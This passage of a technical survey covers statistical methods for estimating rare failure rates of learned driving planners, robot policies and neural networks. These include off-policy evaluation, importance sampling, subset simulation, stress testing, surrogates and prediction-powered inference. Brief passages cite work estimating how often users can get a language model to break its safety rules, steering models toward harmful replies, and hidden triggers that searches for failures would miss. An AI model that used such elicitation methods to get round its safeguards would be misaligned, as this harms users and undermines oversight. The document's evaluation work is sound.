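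Averaging the hourly fits gave predicted crash rates within the 95% intervals for the actual rates at all five intersections, while fitting the hours together did so at three. This test is easy to pass because the intervals are so wide. One prediction of 0.04 crashes a year fell within its interval when the actual figure was 0.33. The published formula for annual crashes also omits the number of near misses per hour, so the agreement in absolute numbers needs checking.

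Counting the crashes in the simulation gave much worse estimates. Three intersections had none. The other two had 1 and 27 in five hours, which scale up to 1,752 and 47,304 a year. Police had recorded two and eight crashes there in three years. A model that has learned realistic near misses may still produce very unrealistic crashes, and a planner's predictor trained on similar data could have the same problem.

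Field data give some support to the extrapolation. In *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson (2017) used 250,000 kilometres of recorded driving to estimate rear-end collisions, and their estimates were reasonable compared with crash statistics. The same three researchers found in *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation* (2017) that the choice of measure for closeness to a collision matters a great deal. One alternative to time to collision is the brake threat number, which is the braking a car needs to avoid a collision divided by the most it can manage. In *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis*, Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues (2026) used it with data from Volvo cars to estimate the average time between failures, with confidence intervals.

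All of this assumes that a collision is a more extreme version of a near miss. Jonasson and Rootzen (2014), in *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies*, tested the assumption on data from a study of 100 cars and found a "severe discrepancy" between crashes in which the car hit the one ahead and near-crashes in which it almost did. This could happen if most near misses involved drivers who braked late, while most crashes involved drivers who were looking away and never braked. For an automated car, the near misses might come from obstacles that the predictor recognises slightly late, and the collisions from a glass barrier that it doesn't recognise at all. The car would reach the barrier at full speed without any earlier near misses, and better data on late braking would not reveal the danger.

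### Actions that nobody took

Logs show only what followed the actions that drivers took, and a new planner will take different ones. Statisticians can partly correct for this by *off-policy evaluation*, which gives more weight to the logged runs that resemble what the new planner would do. The weight of a run is

*w* = product over all steps of [new planner's probability of the action ÷ logged driver's probability of the action]

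and the average of weight times cost estimates the new planner's true cost. Engineers can compare this with the predicted cost to find the planner's optimism.

Suppose a log contains 100,000 merges into traffic. The drivers took a small gap in 1% of them, and the new planner will always take it. The 1,000 merges with a small gap each get a weight of 100 and the other 99,000 get zero, so the estimate uses outcomes from only 1,000 merges. If a small gap leads to a collision once in 1,000 merges on average, there is a 37% chance that none of those 1,000 merges ended in a collision, which would make the estimated risk zero. A single collision gives an estimate of 1 in 1,000, and two give 1 in 500.

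Capping the weights reduces the variance of such estimates but adds some bias, as *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) explains. For hazards, this bias leads to underestimates, because costs here are never negative and a cap can only lower the estimated cost. Capping the weight at 10 in the merging example would divide the estimated collision risk by ten. The reduction is largest for the actions that drivers most avoided.

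Longer plans make the problem much worse because the weights from each step are multiplied together. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) gives an example with one state and two actions. The logged policy chose between the actions at random, and the new policy always picks the same one. Over ten steps, about 98 of 100,000 logged runs would match the new policy, each with a weight of 1,024. Over 20 steps, there is only a 9% chance that any of the runs would match. In *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026), the variances over long horizons often grew too large for the computer to store as ordinary numbers.

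That two-action case should be easy, since the log contains plenty of data on each action. If the recorded state includes everything that affects what happens next, engineers can estimate the effect of each action separately and chain the estimates together. *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026) notes that efficient methods exist under this condition. Without it, variance generally grows exponentially with the horizon, even for methods that combine a model with weights. Driving logs rarely meet the condition. A driver may have taken a small gap only after the other driver waved, and a log that omits the wave will make small gaps look safer than they are.

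Reweighting recorded data cannot estimate the outcome of an action that nobody took. The usual remedies drop the cases without data or give them less weight. *DOLCE* (2025) points out that this changes the quantity being estimated, which doesn't help someone who wants to know about those cases. A planner that outputs one precise steering angle in each situation has this problem almost everywhere, since hardly any logged driver chose exactly that angle.

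### Replaying recorded collisions

A more modest test evaluates the predictor only on actions that someone took. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this for a car in a driving simulator. The planner's learned model includes a *risk head*, a small network that estimates the probability of a collision by each of the next 16 steps, which together span 1.6 seconds. To get enough collisions, the researchers let partly trained drivers make mistakes and staged additional collisions. The resulting 22 million steps contain 30,566 collisions.

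They selected 150 collisions with vehicles, 150 with pedestrians and 150 other collisions, including those with fixed objects, along with 150 stretches without a collision. At each moment from 3 seconds to 0.1 seconds before impact, they gave the model the recorded history and the actions the driver took next. They counted a collision as forecast if the risk head gave it a probability above 0.5. The stricter measure in the table also requires the forecast collision to occur no later than the real one.

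| Collision with | Forecast within 1.6 seconds, from 1 second before impact | Forecast by the time of impact |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 97–100% | 73% at 1.6 seconds before, 90% at 0.1 seconds |
| Pedestrian | 95–97% | 51–61% |
| Other | 91–95% | 31–57% |

The risk head therefore detected nearly all the collisions but often predicted that they would happen later than they did. With the three groups weighted equally, 68% of forecasts at 0.1 seconds before impact met the stricter measure. Vehicles, however, account for 61% of the recorded collisions that qualified for the test. Weighting each group by its share of those collisions raises the figure to about 77%, though real traffic would have a different mix.

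The model raised no false alarms at any of the 4,500 moments from stretches without a collision. But these moments come from only 150 stretches, so a false-alarm rate of 2% per stretch remains possible. At that rate, nearly all alarms in ordinary traffic would be false. The test collisions also came from the model's training data, so the high recall mainly shows what the model had learned from those situations.

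Qu and colleagues then ran the same test on the final system's own driving, in which it had 68 collisions while moving. The risk head still ranked dangerous moments above safe ones, with an AUC of 0.89 two seconds before impact and 0.95 just before it. But its probabilities were far too low. The median stayed below 0.02 up to the collision, and the head gave a probability above 0.5 before only two of the 47 collisions with vehicles (4%) and one of the 20 with pedestrians (5%).

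Looking only at collisions makes any predictor seem too optimistic, so some of this gap could be bad luck. But luck is a poor explanation for the gap in the last tenth of a second before a collision, when it is nearly always unavoidable. The training method should also have made the probabilities too high, because it counted each collision 20 times. If the head had fit its training objective exactly, it would output 0.5 when the true probability was about 1 in 21. A better explanation is that the planner avoids plans with a high predicted risk, so the remaining collisions are mostly those the head missed. To measure how far the head understates the risk, engineers could add up its collision probabilities over all the driving, without counting the same stretch twice, and compare the sum with the number of collisions.

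The risk head was still useful. In an earlier version of the system, adding its estimates to the planner's cost reduced collisions with pedestrians from 20.6 to 12.7 per 100 kilometres. Breaking the replay results down by type of collision also showed that the head was worse at forecasting collisions with pedestrians, who were scarce in the data, than with vehicles. The researchers then added 6.5 million steps to the data, many with pedestrians stepping into the car's path, and retrained the system. Its collisions with pedestrians fell from 8.8 to 5.5 per 100 kilometres.

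## Estimating rare failure rates with fewer simulated trials

Recorded hazards are scarce, but engineers can run a planner in a simulator as often as their computers allow. Each run, or *trial*, draws its own traffic, weather and pedestrians at random, and the share of trials that end in a hazard is an estimate of the hazard probability. This is plain sampling. If the true hazard probability is *h* and the *N* trials are independent, the estimate's standard error, as a share of *h*, is about

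1/√(*N* × *h*)

Engineers should expect to see *N* × *h* hazards in *N* trials, where *h* is the probability of a hazard in each trial. Estimating *h* with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 hazards, which means 10 million trials if *h* is 1 in 100,000. If each trial takes ten seconds to compute, one processor will need more than three years, and engineers have to start again whenever they change the planner. Several methods need far fewer trials because they concentrate on the conditions most likely to lead to a hazard.

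### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* draws dangerous conditions more often than they occur and gives those trials less weight. Let *x* stand for all the random conditions of a trial, *p*(*x*) for their natural probability and *q*(*x*) for their probability in the test. The estimate is

ĥ = (1/*N*) × Σ [*p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ)] × 1(trial *i* ends in a hazard)

If the test draws a condition ten times as often as it really occurs, each draw counts a tenth as much. The estimate is therefore right on average for any *q* that gives a nonzero probability to every condition that can lead to the hazard.

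Suppose a pedestrian suddenly steps into the road in 1 in 1,000 trials, and the car hits 1 in 100 of these pedestrians. If nothing else causes collisions, the probability of a collision is 1 in 100,000 per trial. If engineers make the pedestrian step out in half of all trials, each of those trials has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. In 20,000 trials they should see about 100 collisions, and the estimate is 100 × 0.002/20,000, or 1 in 100,000. The relative error is about 10%. Without making pedestrians step out more often, engineers would need about 10 million trials, 500 times as many, for the same relative error.

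The ideal *q* would draw only conditions that end in a hazard, in their natural proportions. Every trial would then have weight *h*. Renganathan and Booth (2026) point out in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* that a single trial would then give the exact answer. But constructing this *q* requires already knowing *h* and which conditions are dangerous. A poor choice of *q* can be worse than plain sampling. If the test draws some dangerous condition less often than it occurs, each hazard there gets a weight above 1, and a few such hazards can change the estimate substantially.

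### Splitting a rare event into common steps

*Multilevel splitting* reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. Reliability engineers know its most widely used form as *subset simulation*. For a collision, it could work like this:

1. Run 1,000 ordinary trials and record the smallest gap between the car and any other road user.
2. Find the gap that only the closest 100 trials fell below, say two metres. This is the first threshold.
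3. Make small random changes to the conditions of those 100 trials and run them again, until there are 900 more. If a change takes the gap back above two metres, reject it and count the earlier trial again. (The rule for accepting changes also has to keep the conditions in their natural proportions.)
4. Find the gap that the closest tenth of these 1,000 trials fell below, and repeat until about a tenth of the trials at some level end in a collision.

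The hazard probability is then a product:

*h* = P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × … × P(collision, given the last level before it)

Five levels with a probability of 0.1 each give an overall probability of 1 in 100,000. The first level takes 1,000 trials and the other four take 900 each, for a total of 4,600. The squared relative error at each level is 0.9/(1,000 × 0.1) = 0.009. The sum over five levels is 0.045, so the relative error is about 21%. Plain sampling would need about 2.2 million trials for the same precision.

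This calculation assumes that the trials are independent, but 900 of every 1,000 are variations on the same 100 survivors. If this dependence made 1,000 trials only as informative as 250 independent ones, the relative error would double to about 42%. Plain sampling would still need far more trials to match that error.

A bigger problem is that splitting needs a score for how close each trial came to failure, and the wrong score can make it miss some failures. In the example, the first level keeps the 100 trials that came closest to other road users. If the car also hits glass barriers, at full speed and with no earlier close calls, those 100 trials may not include any barriers, and small changes to the trials are unlikely to add one.

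*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (Helal and Elvira, 2025) describes a weakness in an older method that combines splitting with importance sampling. The older method keeps a single sampling distribution and moves it towards the best-scoring sample, so it can settle on one type of failure and undersample the rest. Helal and Elvira's method keeps several distributions and assigns each sample to the nearest. They tested both methods on a two-dimensional problem with three separate failure regions and a failure probability of about 1 in 290. With 200 samples a round, the older method had a relative error of 73%, compared with about 15% for the new one, which used four distributions of 50 samples each.

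Engineers may also have no obvious way to score how close a system came to failing, such as how close an image classifier came to misreading a picture. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) learns a score from data. A neural network turns each case into a point in an abstract space, and the score is the point's closeness to known failures. On misread handwritten digits, the method's average error was 400 to 500 times lower than that of ordinary subset simulation with tuned settings. *SCARCE* also estimates how often users would get a language model to break its safety rules. These estimates were within 2.6% of the reference values on average, although the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. The score depends on labelled examples of failure, so a failure that looks nothing like them may score as safe.

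### Searching for failures

*Adaptive stress testing* uses reinforcement learning to search for failures. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues developed it to test ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. The learner controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as gusts, sensor noise and the movements of other aircraft. It receives a penalty if a trial ends without a failure, and a smaller one if the trial came close. It also receives a penalty for each disturbance, which is larger for less probable disturbances. Over many trials, it learns to cause failures with disturbances that are as likely as possible.

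The search finds a probable route to failure, which helps engineers who want to fix the system. It doesn't give them a failure rate, because the system may fail by many routes. If one route has a probability of 1 in a million and a thousand others have a probability of 1 in 10 million each, the search would report the first route, even though the others add up to 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times the risk.

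A *failure predictor* can serve both purposes. It is a learned model, separate from the predictor the planner uses, that estimates the chance that the system under test will fail from a trial's starting conditions. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) tried the idea on simulated agents that had to either drive a car around a track without hitting the walls or keep a humanoid body standing. A typical fully trained humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Its training had taken 300,000 episodes, so its own record would contain only a handful of falls, far too few to learn from. The researchers therefore trained the failure predictor on earlier versions of the agent, which fell much more often.

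One way to estimate the failure rate is to draw starting conditions from the natural distribution, which takes almost no compute, and run only some of them. The chance of running a condition is proportional to the square root of its predicted failure probability, and weighting the results corrects for this uneven selection. A condition predicted to be 100 times as likely to cause a failure is therefore only ten times as likely to be run. The square root minimises the variance of the estimate when the outcome also depends on chance events after the start. It also leaves more trials for conditions that look less dangerous than selection in direct proportion to the predicted probability would.

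| Task | Plain sampling | With the failure predictor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one crash, driving | 1,000 episodes | 5 | 198 times |
| Find one fall, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the crash rate, driving | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Estimate the fall rate, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

The figures for finding a failure are medians over five agents. An estimate counted as successful if it was within a factor of three of the true rate, and the table shows how many episodes were needed to achieve this 95% of the time. The savings are much smaller for estimating a rate than for finding a failure, because finding a failure requires only one bad condition, whereas an estimate has to cover all of them.

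The researchers also tried rerunning the conditions that had caused failures during training. This method is simple and often much faster than plain sampling, but it found no failures for one humanoid, because the agent had learned to handle those conditions and still failed on others. An engineer who relied on this method would have wrongly concluded that the agent was safe.

The failure predictor can also help choose between agents. Of 50 versions of the humanoid, 36 never fell in 500,000 episodes of random testing, so random testing could not rank those 36. Testing with the failure predictor quickly exposed the weaker versions, and the version selected this way was over three times more reliable.

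The method assumes that weak agents fail in ways that resemble the final agent's failures. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that if the failure predictor rates some dangerous conditions as safe, a test with a limited number of trials will often underestimate the failure rate. Training on weaker agents helps because it usually makes the predictor overestimate the chance of failure. Uesato and colleagues also suggest running plain sampling alongside the method and using the plain-sampling estimate if that sampling finds several failures. This at most doubles the number of trials.

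### Failure types the sampler never visits

In the pedestrian example, suppose the car also hits a glass barrier in 1 in 50,000 ordinary trials, when no pedestrian steps out. The true hazard probability is now 3 in 100,000. The engineers don't know about the barrier and run the same test, with a pedestrian stepping out in 10,000 of the 20,000 trials. There is an 82% chance that the car hits no barrier in the other 10,000. If it hits none, the engineers will report a hazard probability of 1 in 100,000, with a relative error of 10%, when the true probability is three times as high.

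If one barrier collision occurs, it has a weight of about 2, as much as 1,000 pedestrian collisions. The estimate jumps to 11 in 100,000, nearly four times too high. Over many repetitions the low and high estimates average out to the right answer, so the method is still unbiased. But the engineers run the test once, and they will usually get the low estimate.

The usual warning signs don't help. A common one is the *effective sample size*, which measures how evenly the weights are spread. If *w* is the weight of each observed failure, it is

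(Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²

With 100 pedestrian collisions of equal weight, the effective sample size is 100, the highest possible. Adding a single barrier collision with a much larger weight lowers it to 1.2 out of 101. The measure therefore reveals a missing failure type only after the test has found it. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) make the same point about their own method, whose effective sample size can stay high while the true error is arbitrarily large.

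Reserving some trials for ordinary conditions limits the error in the estimate by preventing extreme weights. In the example, half the trials are ordinary, so no weight exceeds 2. But those trials find unknown failure types no faster than plain sampling would. If a failure type occurs once in 10,000 trials, which is ten times the rate the engineers would report, the 10,000 ordinary trials have a 37% chance of missing it. Helal and Elvira's results suggest that more varied starting points and several sampling distributions improve the odds of finding such failures. These methods only help with failures the search can reach.

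### Failure in the predictor's world

So far, each trial has run in a simulator whose outcomes count as the truth. A learned predictor can also act as the simulator, and is often the only one available. The methods above then estimate how often the hazard occurs *in the predictor's forecasts*.

The fast plan has a true collision probability of 1 in 1,000 but a predicted one of 1 in 100,000. With 10 million forecasts, or perhaps 20,000 well-chosen ones, engineers could estimate the predicted probability to within 10%, but their estimate would still be a hundred times too low. More forecasts would make it more precise without correcting that error.

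This kind of sampling is still useful, because a planner's cost estimate can be wrong for two reasons. The predictor may assign the wrong probability to an outcome, or the planner may draw too few forecasts to estimate that probability accurately. In the earlier example of the pedestrian at the kerb, a planner that draws only a few forecasts will usually get none in which she steps out. Importance sampling can fix this second error with little computation, but it can't reveal a hazard to which the predictor assigns zero probability.

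Searching for failures inside a predictor is also subject to model exploitation. The search tends to choose conditions in which the predictor predicts hazards that don't exist, whereas a planner tends to choose plans whose real hazards the predictor has missed. Engineers can catch the false hazards by running the same conditions in a better simulator, but they can't catch the missed ones this way because the search never finds them.

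Hand-built simulators have similar faults, and so do hybrids of the two. The simulated traffic at the Leeds intersections described earlier produced crashes at hundreds of times the recorded rate or more. An efficient sampling method would have measured those simulated rates accurately, but it would not have made them realistic.

### Why a small error matters near the boundary

Engineers had this problem long before learned world models. A detailed simulation of a bridge or an aircraft wing can take hours, so they often fit a fast approximation, called a *surrogate*, and sample that instead. *Evaluation of failure probability via surrogate models* (Li and Xiu, 2010) showed that the resulting estimate of failure probability can be wrong "no matter how accurate the surrogate model is".

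Suppose a car passes parked vehicles with a gap that is normally distributed across trials, with a mean of 85 centimetres and a standard deviation of 20. It touches one of them in about 1 in 100,000 passes. A predictor that makes every gap 10 centimetres too wide will forecast contact in only about 1 in a million, because far out in the tail a small shift in the gap multiplies or divides the probability many times over. The same shift would only lower a failure probability of 50% to 31%, and it would hardly matter for most driving decisions.

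Random errors can be just as misleading. If the forecasts are right on average but have an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, they will predict contact in about 7 in 100,000 passes, seven times the true rate. The errors make the forecast gaps vary more than the real ones, so more forecast gaps fall below zero.

No fixed level of accuracy avoids the problem entirely. If a robot arm catches a post by one millimetre in 1% of its movements, a predictor with errors of up to two millimetres could forecast that the arm always clears the post. Even if the predictor's errors shrink to a tenth of a millimetre, the arm can still catch the post by less than that. Planners may well make such cases more common, because a cost function that rewards short routes will favour plans that pass as close to obstacles as the forecasts allow.

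Li and Xiu's remedy is to use the surrogate when its forecast is far from the failure boundary and run the true system when it is close. In *An efficient surrogate-based method for computing rare failure probability*, Li, Li and Xiu (2011) developed this hybrid method further for rare failures. In the example of the parked vehicles, suppose engineers know that a forecast gap is never wrong by more than 10 centimetres. They make 10 million forecasts and run the true system whenever the forecast gap is below 10 centimetres. If the forecast gaps have the same average and spread as the real ones, this happens about 900 times, and those runs will include every real contact, of which there should be about 100. The engineers get the true rate to within 10% from about 900 runs of the true system instead of 10 million.

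The true system could be a slow, detailed simulator or, if contact is harmless, a real vehicle. The saving depends on knowing how large the surrogate's errors can be. If the predictor doesn't detect a glass barrier, it may forecast a gap of several metres, and the engineers will never run that case on the true system.

Renganathan and Booth use true runs to correct the surrogate, without assuming a limit on its errors. They write the failure probability as

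*h* = P(surrogate forecasts a failure) + P(missed failure) − P(false alarm)

The method estimates the first term from a very large number of low-compute forecasts, and the other two from a small number of true runs weighted by importance sampling. It also uses these runs to improve the surrogate and choose where to sample next. It draws a slowly shrinking share of each batch from the natural distribution, so it would eventually explore everywhere.

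One test was a steel shaft under bending and twisting, with a failure probability of 4.7 in a million. Computing the reference value took 50 million plain samples, and the new method came close to it with fewer than 100 runs of the true model. On a mathematical test function with four separate failure regions, the method had found one region after five runs and all four after 45. A similar earlier method, which lacked the deliberate exploration, consistently overestimated the failure probability.

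These savings are impressive, but they come from problems with two to five inputs, where the true systems are simple formulas. The authors say that both of their statistical models scale poorly to more inputs, and their guarantees assume a fairly smooth system and a known distribution of conditions. A driving scene has far more inputs, and moving a pedestrian by a few centimetres can turn a safe pass into a collision. The correction also covers only the disagreements that the true runs reach, so if the surrogate misses a failure in a region where nobody has run the true system, the estimated correction there is zero. The correction still measures some of the predictor's error directly, as do methods that pair simulated trials with real ones.

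### Rare outputs of a neural network

Sometimes the neural network is itself the system being tested. An engineer may want to know how often a trained controller will output full throttle, or how often a language model will write a certain phrase. Each run of the network then gives a true outcome without a surrogate. The only difficulty is that the output is too rare to appear in a sample of practical size.

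*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies *low probability estimation*, the problem of estimating how likely a model's output is to have some property when the inputs come from an exactly specified distribution. Wu and Hilton tested methods on three small language models, with one, two and four layers, that predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word). They estimated how often a given token would be the model's top prediction when the input was random text of a certain kind. The chosen tokens had probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so plain sampling would nearly always give an estimate of zero.

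They compared importance sampling, which alters inputs to make the target token more likely, with *activation extrapolation*. The second method runs ordinary inputs, records the network's internal activity just before the output and extrapolates to values that would produce the token, without looking for inputs that do. One version splits each recorded activity into two parts, treats the parts as independent and recombines them in every possible way, which turns 65,000 real samples into about 4 billion artificial ones.

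Importance sampling did best, followed by the recombination method. A simpler extrapolation was barely better than a constant guess. The comparison is less precise for the rarest tokens, because the "true" probabilities came from about 4.3 billion plain samples, in which a token with a probability of 1 in a billion would appear only about four times.

Wu and Hilton still see a reason to pursue methods that don't search for examples. They consider a network that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a particular output, so importance sampling would return zero. But treating the output as random easily gives an estimate of 1 in 2²⁵⁶. Any search for examples would also miss a dangerous behaviour whose trigger was similarly well hidden.

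Their setting was limited to independently drawn input tokens and a single output token. Yang and colleagues study longer outputs. They fix the input and estimate how often the model's random choices lead to a rare event in its reply. They train a copy of the model to produce such events more often, then weight each reply by the ratio of its probabilities under the original and the copy. This ratio is a product over all the tokens in the reply, like the weights in off-policy evaluation. If the two models' token probabilities differ by 10% at each of 50 tokens, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of 117. They therefore penalize the copy during training for straying too far from the original, and the strength of the penalty adjusts automatically as the weights become more or less even.

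They tested the method on more than 300 events with two models, of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For the events that were easiest to verify, with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, it was on average over 800 times more efficient than plain sampling, counting the computation needed to train the copy. On the smaller model, with 128 samples per estimate, the estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability in 95% of repetitions. That is precise enough to distinguish 1 in a billion from 1 in a million, but not to choose between two plans whose risks differ by a factor of five.

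Other recent methods have estimated the probabilities of less rare events. According to Yang and colleagues, Angell and colleagues need 10 to 20 times fewer samples at probabilities around 1 in 10,000 by steering a model's internal activity towards harmful replies, but they first need examples of such replies. Dorman and colleagues make random local changes to whole replies. When Yang and colleagues tested that approach on events with known probabilities, it found none of those rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

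The 800-fold gain was measured on a simple kind of event, the appearance of a particular token anywhere in the reply. Researchers can calculate reference values for it by adding up the probability the model gives that token at each step until it first appears. No such shortcut exists for an event like "the agent deletes an important database", so it is hard to check whether the method would work as well for that kind of event. The method would also need a training signal that rises as the model gets closer to the event. If the signal favours only some of the ways the event can happen, the copy may rarely produce the others, and the estimate will usually be too low.

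### Estimates without samples

In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center published a method for estimating a network's average output without running any inputs through it. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) starts from a formula for the distribution of inputs and calculates how each layer transforms it. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a basic neural network in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. Tracking the full distribution of a layer's activity is impossible, so the method keeps a summary. The summary can start with averages, then add how pairs of units vary together, then relationships among three or four units. Each addition makes it more accurate but takes more computation.

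In one test, the task was to estimate how often an output would exceed a high threshold in networks with four hidden layers, each 256 units wide. The computing budget was equivalent to 5,695 plain samples, too few to be much use for events much rarer than 1 in 5,700. The new method kept its relative error below 30% at probabilities 100 times lower, around 1 in 570,000. It continued to beat every alternative in the test until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than plain sampling could handle.

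If this worked for trained networks, it could change how engineers train them. Ordinary training may never sample a very rare, high-loss event, so the network doesn't learn to avoid it. Training on a calculated estimate of the loss would account for the event even if it had never occurred in a sample.

For now, the method works reliably only on networks with random weights, because training gives the weights a structure that the calculation doesn't take into account. This may be why a small network trained on the method's estimates to imitate a random network did slightly worse than one trained in the ordinary way. The most detailed version of the method also did worse than plain sampling on networks with eight hidden layers at the widths tested, although the theory predicts that it would do better on wider networks. The published comparisons count arithmetic operations rather than running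 time, and the current software spends most of its running time on steps that add little to that count.

The researchers conjecture that calculation can always match sampling if one knows how training produced the network. They call this "bold", since it would mean estimating how often one chess program beats another without having them play. A result about random networks is arguably weak evidence for such a general claim. Nobody yet knows whether the method can handle even a small trained network as well as it handles random ones.

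Applying the method to a planner would raise another problem, because the calculation needs an exact formula for the distribution of inputs. Engineers can get one for board games and physics simulations, but not for road traffic. They would have to use a model of the traffic instead, and if that model left out the glass barrier, the calculated collision rate wouldn't include collisions with it.

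## Combining simulated trials with a few real ones

Engineers can run as many simulated trials as they like, but the simulated failure rate may be wrong. Real trials give the right rate on average but cost too much to repeat thousands of times. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small number of real trials to measure how far off the simulator is, then corrects the simulated rate.

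### Averaging and correcting

Suppose a robot arm has to put cups on a shelf, and failures are common:

1. Engineers simulate 10,000 trials with random starting conditions. The arm fails in 20% of them.
2. They draw 100 more starting conditions and run each one twice, once in the simulator and once with the real arm. The real arm fails 25 times and the simulated arm 19 times, a difference of 6 percentage points.
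3. They add this difference to the simulated average, which gives an estimated failure rate of 26%.
4. They calculate a confidence interval that allows for chance in both parts.

With *N* simulated trials and *n* pairs, let *f* be 1 for a simulated failure and *y* be 1 for a real one, and 0 otherwise. Then

estimate = (1/*N*) Σ *f*ⱼ + (1/*n*) Σ (*y*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ)

squared standard error = Var(*f*)/*N* + Var(*y* − *f*)/*n*

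*PERRY* (2025) applies the idea to policies. It describes the first term as a low-variance estimate and the second as a correction that keeps the result valid even if the model is wrong.

If both arms failed in 16 of the 100 pairs, only the real arm in 9, and only the simulated arm in 3, the 95% interval is 26% plus or minus 6.7 points. The 100 real trials alone would give 25% plus or minus 8.5 points, and matching the narrower interval would take about 160 real trials. The combined interval is narrower because the 16 shared failures cancel in the difference. A simulator with exactly the right failure rate could still be useless if it failed in different trials from the real arm.

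Engineers can guard against an unhelpful simulator by multiplying the simulated results by a coefficient chosen to minimise the estimate's variance. *Sim2Val* (2025) does this to combine results from different test platforms. With enough simulated data, the variance falls to 1 − ρ² times that of the real trials alone, where ρ is the correlation between paired simulated and real results. If the correlation is zero, the best coefficient is also zero, and the estimate uses only the real trials.

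### Sixty paired trials with a robot arm

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tried the method on a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them on a plate or in a box. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, made a 3D model of each from a single photo, and rebuilt the arm, table and cameras in a simulator. A real trial scored 0 if the arm grasped nothing and 1 if it completed the task, with partial credit in between.

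| Policy tested | Pairs | Extra simulated cases | Correlation | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on one object, tested on many | 60 | 700 | about 0.7 | over 25% |
| General-purpose, four starting positions | 60 | 2,100 | 0.59 | over 20% |
| General-purpose, three easier positions | 60 | 2,100 | −0.05 | none |

In the first row, each pair is one object, and its real score is an average over five attempts, so the 60 pairs took 300 real attempts. In the second row, the interval stopped shrinking after about 500 extra simulations because most of the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 pairs.

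The third row leaves out the hardest starting position. Without it, the average real score was 0.98, so few failures remained to predict, and the simulator's failures did not coincide with them. The paired differences had twice the variance of the real scores, so the researchers would have done better to ignore the simulator.

The method also assumes that the extra simulated cases come from the same distribution as the real ones, but Badithela and colleagues had to take their extra objects from a different library. In the four-position test, the simulated score was 0.77 on these objects and 0.82 on the objects with real counterparts. This difference lowers the estimated real score from about 0.83 to 0.78, and the paired trials can't show whether that adjustment is correct.

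### Three hundred real trials and a rare hazard

The fast plan's true collision rate is 1 in 1,000, but the predictor's rate is 1 in 100,000. Suppose engineers run a million simulated trials and 300 real ones, each paired with a simulated trial. The chance that no real trial ends in a collision is 74%. If none does, the correction is almost certainly zero, and the estimate stays at about 1 in 100,000, which is a hundred times too low.

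There is a 22% chance of exactly one real collision. The correction is then 1/300, which makes the estimate more than three times too high.

The interval can be even more misleading than the estimate. If all 300 differences are zero, their observed variance is also zero, so the formula above treats the correction as exact. The million simulated trials would contain about ten collisions, giving a 95% interval of about 0.4 to 1.6 collisions per 100,000 trials, when the true rate is 100 per 100,000. Badithela and colleagues avoid this with a method that is valid for any number of trials. Its interval must allow for hazards that 300 trials could easily have missed, so here it would be about as wide as one from the real trials alone, or wider.

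A better simulator helps less than one might expect. Iyanda and Arief (2026), in *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations*, worked out how much variance a yes-or-no predictor can remove when engineers use the best coefficient. As the event becomes rarer, the share removed approaches

event recall × precision

provided that precision doesn't fall towards zero. For a predictor that misses the hazard altogether, recall is zero and so is the gain. With 90% recall and 90% precision, 81% of the variance goes. Estimating the fast plan's collision rate to within a relative error of 10% would then take 19,000 real trials instead of 100,000.

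Precision that high is unlikely for a rare hazard. A predictor discussed earlier forecast 86% of collisions and raised false alarms in 1% of safe cases. At a hazard probability of 1 in 10,000, using it with the coefficient would remove only 0.7% of the variance. Without the coefficient, its false alarms would make the variance about 100 times larger than with real trials alone.

Chance also limits the gain. In the earlier pedestrian example, someone steps out in 1 in 1,000 trials, and the car hits 1 in 100 of these people. A predictor that flagged every trial in which someone steps out, but couldn't distinguish those that end in a collision, would have 100% recall and 1% precision. It could remove about 1% of the variance.

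Iyanda and Arief got much better results on simulated overloads of power lines. A predictor that used a single measurement removed about a quarter of the variance, and a stronger one removed about 60%, at probabilities from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million. But the trials that stood in for real ones in their study were also simulations. For an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000, removing 60% of the variance would cut the runs needed to estimate that probability within 10% at 95% confidence from about 4 million to 1.6 million. That many runs is feasible on computers but not with real cars.

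### Getting more from each real trial

The engineers in these examples chose their real trials at random. They could instead use importance sampling to estimate the correction, testing risky conditions more often and giving those results less weight. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) includes a version of this for collecting true answers to compare with a model's predictions, and Badithela and colleagues suggest it as a next step for robots.

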